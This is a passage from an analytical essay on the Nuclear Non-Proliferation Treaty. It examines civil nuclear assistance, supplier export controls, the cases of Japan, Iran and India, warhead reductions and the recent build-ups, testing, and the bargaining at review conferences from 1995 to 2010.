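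The assistance also isn't really a reward for joining the NPT. The IAEA was founded in 1957, eleven years before governments signed the treaty, and a state can belong to one without the other. India, Pakistan and Israel are members of the agency but have never joined the NPT, and Pakistan has long received the agency's technical help.

Reactors are sold commercially. When the United Arab Emirates ordered four from a South Korean consortium in 2009, the contract was worth about $20 billion, or about 200 times the IAEA fund's present annual size. Only about thirty countries run nuclear power plants. Most of the others lack them because they have small grids, cheaper sources of power or no way to borrow the money, not because they were refused one. Article IV does not address any of these reasons.

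### The explosions nobody wanted

Article V promised other states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, an idea that now seems bizarre. Engineers in the 1960s hoped to use the explosions to dig canals and harbours and to free natural gas from rock. The nuclear powers were to make these benefits available through an international body, at a price that excluded research and development costs.

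Peaceful nuclear explosions proved impractical before any nuclear power had to provide them to other countries. American tests released natural gas, but it was slightly radioactive and customers did not want it. Digging a canal would have released fallout into the air, and the 1963 partial test ban prohibited such explosions if the fallout crossed a border. In 1970 an American commission on a new canal across Central America advised against relying on nuclear excavation. The Soviet Union continued its program and had carried out more than 120 such explosions by 1988, but no international service was ever set up.

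India's supposedly peaceful test in 1974 also discredited the idea of peaceful nuclear explosions, because India had plainly learned how to make a bomb. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, and the 2000 review conference agreed to interpret Article V in light of that ban. The non-nuclear-weapon states thus lost the benefit Article V had promised them, but it was worth little.

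### How the suppliers changed the terms

The plutonium in India's device came from a research reactor that Canada supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use them peacefully, but nobody inspected the reactor. Suppliers concluded that such promises were not enough and tightened their terms in stages over almost forty years.

Later in 1974 a committee of exporters published a "trigger list" of items that should be exported only under IAEA safeguards. The list made Article III somewhat more precise, since the article requires safeguards on specialised equipment but doesn't list any. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that exporters also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at first known as the London Club, to set voluntary guidelines for sensitive sales. One advantage of a separate group was that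 France, a major exporter still outside the treaty, could join.

The group's guidelines, published in 1978, asked members to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the group made safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities a condition of supply. Previously, a seller could require safeguards only on the item sold. The group also began to control "dual-use" goods, such as precision machine tools, that have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Since 2011 its members have agreed to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to treaty members that comply with their safeguards obligations and meet several other tests.

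Enrichment and reprocessing are contested because their civil and military versions are so similar. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to around 4 or 5 per cent for most power reactors, and the same machines can raise it to about 90 per cent for a bomb. Reaching reactor grade takes more than half of the work needed to reach bomb grade. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or a weapon. Robichaud writes that a state can keep its treaty obligations while coming "a screw's turn from assembling a weapon".

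Iran and many non-aligned states argue that the right in Article IV covers the whole fuel cycle. The United States has usually answered that the article mentions no right to enrich. The text partly supports the first view. It protects the "production" of nuclear energy without excluding any method, and the only limits it names are the bans on transferring and acquiring weapons. But the right to develop a technology does not include a right to buy it, so a supplier can decline to sell centrifuges without infringing the buyer's Article IV right. A government that forces another to dismantle its own civil centrifuges needs further justification, such as a breach of safeguards.

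The suppliers can also argue that the treaty promises the fullest *possible* exchange, and that less was possible after 1974. This is reasonable, because India's test that year had shown the danger. But the exporters decided among themselves how much was possible. Article III requires safeguards that avoid hampering economic and technological development, and a buyer in 1970 could fairly have believed that accepting inspection was all it had to do. The exporters' group then added conditions without amending the treaty, and most of its potential customers had no vote.

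### Japan and Iran

Japan has received about as much as any non-nuclear-weapon state could hope for. It enriches uranium and has built reprocessing plants. In 1977 the Carter administration, which was trying to discourage reprocessing everywhere, objected to the first plant, which was to reprocess fuel from the United States. The two governments compromised, and an agreement that took effect in 1988 gave Japan advance American consent for decades of reprocessing. Japan now owns roughly 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms could be enough for one bomb, so Japan's plutonium could be enough for more than 5,000.

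Iran also benefited from this access at first. Under the Shah it bought a research reactor from the United States and ordered power reactors at Bushehr from a West German firm. The firm left after the 1979 revolution, the United States turned hostile, and Russia eventually finished one of the reactors. Iran bought enrichment technology secretly, partly from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and hid the work from inspectors until an opposition group exposed it in 2002.

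In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, which demanded that it stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it did not. A 2015 deal let Iran enrich small amounts to a low level under close inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched far beyond its limits. Mohammad Javad Zarif, then foreign minister, complained in 2019 that the world powers had recognised Iran's right to enrich after twelve years of talks, and that President Trump was denying that right again. His remarks come from a former colleague's memoir, summarised in AGSI's *Is Iran Planning to Withdraw From the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (2026). American officials never accepted that description, saying they had tolerated an Iranian programme without conceding a right to one.

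Compliance explains much of the contrast. Japan accepted the Additional Protocol early and declared its plants, while Iran concealed its own. But South Korea is also an American ally and a treaty member, and for decades Washington withheld from it the consent to enrich and reprocess that it gave Japan. South Korea had a weapons programme in the 1970s and later admitted some small undeclared experiments, so the caution had a basis. Still, such decisions rest on a supplier's judgement of what a government may want in twenty years, and it is hard to imagine an adversary ever getting the benefit of the doubt that Japan got.

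### The exemption for India

If civil nuclear technology was payment for giving up the bomb, India should not have received it after testing a nuclear device in 1974. Most suppliers largely withheld it for the next three decades. Then in 2005 the Bush administration, which wanted India as a partner and a counterweight to China, offered it civil nuclear trade. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that recipients must accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The group decides by consensus, so Austria, Ireland or New Zealand, which had all resisted the exemption, could have blocked it, but they gave way under American pressure.

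In return, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, accepted a version of the Additional Protocol and repeated its promise not to test. Supporters of the deal argued that more inspection was better than none, and that India would never join the treaty anyway. They were probably right. But India kept its weapons and eight uninspected power reactors, and it could now import fuel for the inspected ones. Critics pointed out that this left more of its own scarce uranium for bombs.

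The exemption damaged the idea of a bargain more than it damaged efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. States such as Brazil and South Africa had given up their weapons programmes, or actual weapons, and accepted full safeguards to become eligible for this trade, while India became eligible because it was important to Washington. Pakistan asked for its own exemption and did not get one, but China kept building reactors there.

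### Does the payment spread the bomb?

In 1959 Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister who began the campaign for a nonproliferation treaty, warned the UN about civil reactors. According to NuclearPolicy101, he said that they produce plutonium as a by-product and that having them would make it harder for a government to resist domestic pressure for a bomb.

The American political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested a version of this worry in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) and in a book, *Atomic Assistance* (2012). He compared more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements, signed by pairs of states between 1950 and 2000, with the dates on which states began weapons programmes or acquired weapons. States that had received civil help were more likely to do both, especially if they also faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that training and equipment make a bomb cheaper and leaders more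 confident of success. A government may accept the help with no thought of weapons, then use it for a weapons programme years later when a neighbour becomes dangerous.

The causation could run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor. Fuhrmann tried to allow for this, but a government's secret intentions are hard to infer from statistics. He also counted a signed agreement as help received, though some agreements led to very little. Weapons programmes are rare, so a few cases can change the result a lot. Most states that received help never tried to build a bomb.

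Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) instead attributes the danger to "sensitive" assistance, such as enrichment plants and weapon designs, which the suppliers have tried hardest to stop. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) finds that states with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons. Such programmes add technical capacity, but they also attract attention and make a country depend on foreign fuel and parts, so sanctions would hurt more.

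Fuhrmann and Miller measure different things, and both may be right. Fuhrmann includes research reactors and training, the kinds of help India used. Miller looks at power programmes, which tie a country to its suppliers for decades. Civil nuclear help probably makes a bomb easier to build for the few governments with a strong reason to want one. If so, Article IV somewhat undermines Article II, and suppliers have a legitimate reason to withhold some of the help they promised. This also suits the suppliers, because it lets them decide how much to withhold.

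### How much the suppliers paid

The suppliers have provided the cheaper benefits fairly widely, to treaty members and others. They have sold reactors to most states that could afford them and were not under suspicion, but have mostly withheld the means of making fuel, which a few governments wanted more than any other benefit. Treaty members have still received substantial benefits in return, though those with no nuclear industry have received very little. The suppliers' record on access is better than the five nuclear powers' record on disarmament.

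The suppliers also kept control after the sale. A power reactor can run for sixty years and needs fuel and spare parts throughout, so an exporter can deliver in instalments and stop if the buyer misbehaves. Delivery in instalments is the usual remedy for a commitment problem, but here it protects only the sellers. The buyers' main protection is competition between exporters, as when Russia took over the Bushehr reactor project in Iran. Competition protects them less when they want fuel-making technology, because the exporters have largely agreed to restrict its sale.

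Buyers who accept every restriction are not necessarily safe either. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing in 2009. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the agency's board that a drone damaged an electrical installation at the UAE's Barakah nuclear power plant on 17 May 2026, during the war between Iran, Israel and the United States, and that the plant had to fall back on diesel generators.

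### The attacks on Iran's safeguarded sites

Export controls can stop a state from buying a technology, but Iran had already built its own. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance because it had not cooperated with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) reports that Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day. The United States joined during the twelve-day war that followed. The main targets included enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which were under IAEA safeguards. Israel had also bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq in 1981, but in 2025 the United States, one of the treaty's sponsors, took part.

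Iran's parliament responded with a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi told the IAEA board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not the bombed ones. The United States and Israel began new strikes on 28 February 2026. After Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum in June, Grossi expected inspections to resume, but a senior Iranian diplomat ruled out access to the bombed sites before a final agreement and an end to all sanctions, according to Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026).

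On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reported the Iranian foreign ministry's reply that any "non-compliance" was a result of the attacks. This is a fair answer about the bombed sites, some of which Iran says are unsafe to enter. It does not explain the uranium traces, because the board made that finding before the attacks began.

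The sanctions from the earlier referral had already returned in 2025 with the Council's old resolutions. New ones are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. The greater worry is Iran's 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. The June 2025 strikes destroyed equipment, but they also left inspectors unable to verify this stockpile. Iran had enriched it up to 60 per cent, and ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives Grossi's estimate that with further enrichment it could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

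In November Iran told the UN nuclear agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. Iran still affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume safeguards when conditions allow (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Inspectors did visit the Bushehr reactor, which runs on Russian fuel, in September.

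Iran therefore remains a member of the treaty in early December 2026, still bound by its safeguards obligations but largely not meeting them. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the Iranian parliament's national security committee, says it could act quickly on the withdrawal bills once the leadership agrees. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, has suggested that Iran may leave if the war resumes, RIA Novosti reported. In August he argued that membership did nothing to prevent an American attack.

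Rezaei has a point, and Iran would have a plausible legal case for leaving. Article X requires extraordinary events "related to the subject matter" of the treaty, and the bombing of safeguarded nuclear plants seems to qualify. But Russia and China do not support an exit, according to the Russian newspaper Izvestia. Withdrawal would end the safeguards agreement that Iran signed under the treaty, could endanger its supply of Russian fuel, and would give Israel and the United States a new reason to attack. For now, Tehran probably gains more from threatening to leave than it would from leaving.

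## What the five nuclear-weapon states have done with their arsenals

The five nuclear-weapon states had about 39,000 warheads in 1968, when governments began to sign the NPT. The total rose to more than 70,000 in 1986, then fell quickly as the Cold War ended. In January 2026 it was about 11,700.

The table's figures up to 1991 come from CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which reproduces yearly estimates by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen. The figures for 2026 are Kristensen and Korda's. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, while stored warheads need some preparation before use. A country's military stockpile includes both. Retired warheads have left the stockpile but are still intact.

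| | 1968 | 1986 | 1991 | 2026 | Deployed, 2026 | Stored, 2026 | Retired, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29,224 | 24,401 | 17,287 | 5,042 | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 9,399 | 45,000 | 35,000 | 5,420 | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 |
| Britain | 280 | 300 | 300 | 225 | 120 | 105 | 0 |
| France | 36 | 355 | 540 | 370 | 280 | 10 | 80 |
| China | 35 | 425 | 435 | 620 | 34 | 586 | 0 |
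| Total | 38,974 | 70,481 | 53,562 | 11,677 | 4,000 | 5,235 | 2,442 |

The older figures for Britain and China are uncertain. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, reported new evidence that Britain's stockpile peaked at about 500 warheads in the 1970s, well above earlier estimates. In 2006 they had also halved their estimate for China because of new information, so the Chinese figures for 1986 and 1991 are probably too high. Neither correction changes the total much, because the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) built about 97 per cent of the world's warheads.

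The five have cut their total number of intact warheads by 83 per cent since 1986. The cut is slightly bigger without retired warheads, because these are a larger share of the total now than they were then. Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) estimates that the Soviet Union had 4,277 retired warheads in 1986. Subtracting those from the 1986 total, and 2,442 retired warheads from the 2026 total, gives a fall from about 66,200 to 9,235, or 86 per cent.

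The starting date matters more. Measured from 1968, when the treaty opened for signature, the five states' combined cut is 70 per cent. Russia's cut since then is only 42 per cent, because the Soviet Union built most of its arsenal after signing. France and China have more warheads than in 1968, but neither joined the treaty until 1992. Since joining, France has cut its usable warheads by nearly half, while China has added to its arsenal.

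### The agreements behind the cuts

The first American and Soviet agreement on strategic (long-range) arms, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, and the Soviet arsenal tripled by 1986.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further by abolishing a whole class of missile. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each let the other's inspectors verify the destruction. The treaty allowed them to remove and keep the nuclear warheads. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

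The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. A treaty signed in Moscow in 2002 set a lower limit, and New START, which took effect in February 2011, lowered it to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. This helps explain the gap between the 1,549 strategic warheads that Russia declared in September 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*, and the 1,796 that Kristensen and Korda estimate it now deploys.

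Some of the largest cuts came from unilateral announcements rather than treaties. In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its short-range ground-launched nuclear weapons and take tactical ones off its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps within days. Both governments worried that the Soviet Union might lose control of its weapons as it broke up, and negotiating a treaty would have taken years. The announcements were not legally binding, and neither side could verify what the other did.

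The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* reports that the vast majority of the American reduction took place under George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush, and that cuts since 2008 have been slow and limited. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) places the overwhelming majority of the worldwide reduction in the 1990s. This is more accurate for usable warheads than for the total including retired ones, because Russia retired weapons much faster than it dismantled them. Brookings estimates that it had 12,278 retired warheads in 1996, almost three times as many as ten years before.

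The timing makes it hard to give the NPT much credit for the cuts. The arsenals peaked sixteen years after Article VI took effect, and they shrank when the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States had kept thousands of warheads in Europe to stop a Soviet tank attack through Germany. After the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, firing them eastwards would have hit countries that wanted to join NATO. The Soviet Union could no longer afford its forces. The treaty may have made cuts easier to defend at home, but it had not produced them while Washington and Moscow still thought they needed the weapons.

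### Why the cuts did not threaten possession

Arms control agreements mostly limited missiles, bombers and the warheads deployed on them. Kristensen and Norris point out that the agreements did not require anyone to destroy warheads and did not cover stored or tactical ones. A government could comply with New START by moving a warhead from a missile into storage.

Dismantling warheads is not necessarily disarmament either. By 2013 the United States had taken apart almost 59,000 of the 66,500 warheads it had ever built, but it did most of this before 1990, while replacing old models with new ones. It also kept nearly 20,000 of the plutonium cores, the hardest part of a warhead to make. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme, enough for about 20,000 warheads by the usual estimate, and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel.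 This is harder to reverse than taking warheads apart and keeping the cores.

The cuts were also militarily easy. A few hundred warheads that can survive a surprise attack are enough to destroy any country, and Kristensen and colleagues note that no state apart from the United States and Russia sees a need for more than that. The thirty-thousandth warhead added cost and risk of accidents but almost no security. Washington and Moscow could therefore give up tens of thousands of weapons without weakening their ability to deter an attack, and the weapons they kept are more capable than those of the 1950s. Britain and France have cut too, but each stopped at the number it thought its deterrent required. None of the five has yet made a cut that would leave it unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons, as disarmament would eventually require.

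### Growth after New START

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, which ended inspections and data exchanges, though both sides said they would respect the treaty's limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to those limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The United States did not take up the offer, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that American and Russian nuclear forces are under no agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

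Either country could now add hundreds of warheads to the missiles it already has, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026). For example, the 400 American land-based missiles carry one warhead each, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that another 400 warheads for them are in storage.

China had roughly 250 warheads in 2013 and about 620 in January 2026. It now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and the American defence department believes it has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new fields of silos. China traditionally stored its warheads away from its missiles, but Kristensen and Korda estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that it may now keep about 34 of them deployed. Its stockpile is still about a sixth the size of the American one. In 2022 the United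 States forecast that China would have about 1,000 warheads by 2030.

France and Britain have reversed earlier reductions, at least on paper. In early 2026 France announced that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. It also plans to base two more squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft in eastern France by 2035. Britain had promised to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. In 2021 it instead raised the ceiling to 260 and stopped publishing figures, although it probably still has about 225. It is building four new missile submarines, and in 2025 it decided to buy twelve F-35A aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs. The aircraft will give its air force a nuclear role for the first time since 1998.

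The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers all at once. In April 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that operating and modernising American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. That figure may well prove too low. The new land-based missile, Sentinel, is about 81 per cent over its original cost estimate and at least four years late. *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States*, on GlobalMilitary.net, puts weapons funding for the government's warhead agency at $24.9 billion in the 2026 fiscal year, a rise of 29 per cent.

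One of the new American weapons is a nuclear cruise missile for submarines. Kristensen and Korda say it directly violates a 1992 American pledge not to develop such a weapon. They add that, depending on the choice of warhead, it could bring the first significant increase in the American stockpile since 1996. The pledge was a political promise, like the withdrawals of 1991, so a later president could drop it without breaking a treaty.

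Russia has almost finished replacing its Soviet-era strategic weapons, though its new heavy missile, Sarmat, is more than eight years late and has failed most of its test launches. In October 2025 Russia tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and said it flew for about fifteen hours. Since 2020 American officials have predicted a large increase in Russia's tactical warheads, but in March 2026 the State Department reported no sign of one.

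The number of usable warheads worldwide rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). SIPRI's estimate grew by about 130 warheads, but about 90 of them are Russian, and most of those reflect a reassessment of forces Russia already had. China added around 20.

Dismantling has slowed as well. The United States dismantled only 69 retired warheads in 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*. The fall in SIPRI's estimate of retired US warheads suggests that the country dismantled about 135 in 2025. At that rate, it would need ten years to clear the backlog.

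### Nuclear testing

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. Among the five, Britain and France ratified it in 1998. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and the US Senate voted against it in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

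All five nevertheless stopped testing. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. This is one of the better parts of their record, since the United States alone had conducted more than a thousand tests. But the end of testing has not stopped the development of new warheads, which many supporters of a ban had hoped it would. The United States plans to introduce the W93, its first new warhead design since the Cold War, in the mid-2030s. Its designers can use computer models, data from old tests, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction instead of new nuclear tests.

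In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions, which left it unclear what had changed. The American government has since accused China of conducting a banned test in 2020. China says it respects its moratorium.

Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the American delegation tried to remove support for the test ban treaty from the conference's draft text, but most other states insisted on keeping it. On 21 May, near the end of the conference, the United States, Britain and France endorsed work on detecting tests of any size, to help ensure that nuclear-weapon states keep to a "zero-yield" standard, which forbids even very small nuclear explosions. Better monitoring could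 settle accusations like the one against China, but if the treaty were in force, its members could also demand an inspection of the test site.

### The record on four measures

The wording of Article VI suggests looking for an end to the arms race, reductions, negotiations and eventual elimination, but it sets no numerical targets.

The Cold War arms race ended roughly twenty years after the treaty took effect. American officials have long cited this as compliance, and for a while it was a good answer. But the United States, Russia and China are now in a new arms competition, and each blames another. At the 2026 conference, the American representative, Christopher Yeaw, focused on China's build-up. China's Sun Xiaobo replied that "one certain country" was exaggerating threats as a pretext for spending trillions on nuclear modernisation. Russia and China both regretted that Washington had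 not agreed to a successor to New START. China can also say that it is far behind the other two and still promises never to use nuclear weapons first.

The new competition is slow by historical standards. The United States added more than 5,600 warheads in 1959 alone, by Norris and Kristensen's estimate, while China now adds a few dozen in a typical year. But the five states, which were late to meet this part of the pledge, are now failing to meet it, because the three countries are competing in missiles, submarines and warning systems as well as warheads, with no agreed limits.

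The five have a much better case on reductions. The US National Nuclear Security Administration's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) puts the American stockpile at 3,748 warheads in September 2023, 88 per cent below its 1967 peak of 31,255 and 83 per cent below its level when the Berlin Wall fell. Russia has made cuts on a similar scale, and the British and French arsenals are around half as large as they once were. These reductions seem to count even though they were in the holders' own interest, which critics sometimes treat as making them worthless. Article VI does not require selfless motives, and a world with 12,000 warheads is safer than one with 70,000. But the cuts have almost stopped, which weakens the five's case. China has made no comparable reduction and argues that the countries with the largest arsenals should go first.

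Kimball wrote in June 2026 that no nuclear-armed states were negotiating to limit or reduce nuclear weapons. At the beginning of December, the Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) was still calling on Russia and the United States to return to sustained talks. It made the appeal at a conference on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a separate 2017 agreement that no nuclear-armed state has joined.

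Each of the three largest powers says it is willing to talk on the right terms. The United States has proposed discussions among all five about transparency, reducing risks and nuclear testing, and Britain and France support the idea. Kimball considers the offer vague and fears that talks among five such different states could lead to inaction. Russia's offer to keep to the old limits was more specific, but it covered only one year, and Russia had already stopped the inspections that would have let the United States check its compliance. China says it has "no interest" in the American proposal, which it sees as an attempt to shift responsibility onto others. China's smaller arsenal is a good reason to ask the other two for deeper cuts, but a poor reason to stay out of talks, because Article VI binds every party.

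The case against the five is strongest on negotiation, because every reading of the article requires at least a sincere attempt to negotiate. At the 2026 conference they cooperated mainly to weaken the draft text. Flatoff and Kimball describe them as working together "methodically" to remove specific commitments. The last version called only for a constructive dialogue among them that "could facilitate future arms control discussions". It did not commit them to begin negotiations, or even to hold discussions urgently.

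None of the five has eliminated its arsenal or set a date for doing so. They say that Article VI has no deadline and that disarmament has to proceed in steps and depends on conditions in the rest of the world. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that the nuclear-armed states appear to plan on keeping large arsenals indefinitely, in conflict with the NPT's objective and spirit. Their procurement plans support that conclusion. The United States expects to keep its current land-based missiles until at least 2050 because their replacements are late, and the last of the submarines it is now building should serve into the 2080s. Governments can scrap weapons early, but none of the five has published a plan for defending itself without nuclear weapons.

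## How other states have tried to enforce the pledge

No court will order the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm, so the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have relied on political pressure. They have applied it mainly at review conferences and, since 2017, through a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons. In 1995 they also had a say in whether the NPT would continue.

Of the eleven review conferences held since 1975, four (1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010) ended with an agreed review of the treaty. Under the consensus rule, a text on disarmament passes only if none of the five nuclear powers objects. The main restraint on them is embarrassment, because a government that alone blocks a popular text takes the blame for the failure.

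According to Chatham House, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to reach consensus at the 1985 review conference, although their arsenals were near their peak and Israel had bombed a safeguarded Iraqi reactor four years earlier. The final declaration recorded the conference's worst dispute without resolving it, saying that all but certain states deeply regretted the lack of a complete ban on nuclear tests. In 1990 Mexico refused to accept another weak passage on testing, and that conference ended without a declaration. The non-nuclear-weapon states can therefore use the veto too, but they can only veto a document that they want more than the five nuclear-weapon states do.

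### The price of permanence in 1995

When the treaty's initial term ended in 1995, a majority of all parties had to decide how long to extend it. For once, the five nuclear powers could not block what they disliked, and they needed other states' votes.

The five and their allies wanted the treaty to be permanent. Indonesia, Iran, Malaysia, Nigeria and seven other states instead proposed 25-year terms that would renew automatically unless a majority of parties objected. They argued that a permanent treaty would make the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent, and that the five would take Article VI more seriously if they faced a renewal conference every 25 years.

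Canada had collected more than a hundred sponsors for extending the treaty indefinitely, which was already a majority, so opponents could not win a vote. Many of the sponsors were American allies, and the United States had lobbied others hard for months. But a permanent treaty also appealed to governments that worried a neighbour's promise not to build a bomb would lapse if the treaty did.

The minority could still bargain by withholding its consent, because the five did not want to win by a divided vote that a large group of resentful members might have treated as illegitimate. South Africa, which had dismantled its own bombs a few years earlier and had a new democratic government, offered a compromise. It had considered supporting renewable terms, but at the conference its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, backed indefinite extension along with a set of disarmament principles and a stronger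 review process to measure progress against them. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, negotiated the details with a small group of delegations. On 11 May 1995 the parties adopted the package without a vote.

Supporters called it "permanence with accountability". The parties agreed to hold preparatory meetings in each of the three years before a review conference. They also agreed on principles that called for a nuclear test ban treaty by the end of 1996, an early treaty to stop the production of nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the five to reduce their arsenals.

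The Arab states received a resolution on the Middle East, sponsored by the United States, Russia and Britain. It called for a zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and for states in the region to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, which in practice meant Israel. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) describes the resolution as an essential part of what persuaded Arab governments to accept the treaty's permanent extension. The zone still does not exist, and Israel remains outside the treaty.

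The extension took legal effect at once and without conditions, while the principles were political commitments to be met later. The principles asked for "utmost restraint" until a test ban was ready, but China tested a nuclear weapon four days after the decision, and in June France announced a new series of tests in the Pacific. Both countries later stopped testing, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, within the promised time.

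That was the best result the non-nuclear-weapon states got for their votes, and it was the only promise with a date. The date probably helped, though talks on the ban had begun in January 1994 and might have succeeded anyway. The treaty on nuclear material had no date, and according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, a handful of states have kept talks on it from starting since the mid-1990s by using the consensus rule at the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva.

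A 25-year extension would have put the next decision in 2020, when relations among the great powers were already bad. A refusal to renew would have released every member from its promises, including Iran and Saudi Arabia. Most members would surely have renewed, but the five nuclear powers would again have wanted a broad majority, and the other states could again have asked for something in return. By agreeing to make the treaty permanent, those states gave up a modest bargaining position that they would have had every 25 years.

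### The promises of 2000 and 2010

The next conference, in 2000, produced the strongest disarmament text in the treaty's history. In 1998 a group of middle-sized countries, including Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden, had formed the New Agenda Coalition to press for disarmament. It included both Western and non-aligned states, so the five could not easily dismiss it as speaking for either bloc. At the conference it negotiated with them directly and obtained an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals completely.

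The undertaking was one of thirteen practical steps. Others called for the test ban to enter into force soon, a treaty on nuclear material within five years, irreversible cuts, a smaller role for nuclear weapons in security policies, and regular reports. The United States and Russia were also to bring START II, their second strategic arms treaty, into force and to preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences.

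Much of what was agreed in 2000 collapsed within two years. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, and Russia responded the next day by declaring that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never taken effect. At the 2005 conference, the Bush administration refused to be judged by the steps agreed in 2000. Delegates spent more than two weeks arguing about the agenda and agreed on nothing of substance.

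The mood was better at the 2010 conference. President Obama had endorsed a world without nuclear weapons, and he and President Medvedev had signed New START a month earlier. The parties adopted an action plan with 64 points, by Gaillot's count in *Is the NPT too big to fail?* (2026). Its disarmament section repeated the undertaking of 2000 and asked the five to "accelerate concrete progress". An early draft called for them to open talks by 2011 and prepared for a 2014 conference on a timetable for elimination, but the five rejected these dates. The final plan required them only to report on their progress in 2014, and their reports contained little comparable detail.

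The conferences of 2000 and 2010 count as successes because the parties agreed on a text, but they achieved much less if judged by what the five did afterwards. New START took effect, but the United States and Russia had negotiated it before the 2010 plan. The texts did give critics something more specific to quote than Article VI. At the latest conference, the New Agenda Coalition (2026) was still asking the five to recommit to the thirteen steps and the 2010 plan, and it proposed targets, indicators and deadlines to measure whether the five were carrying them out.

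### The failures of 2015 and 2022

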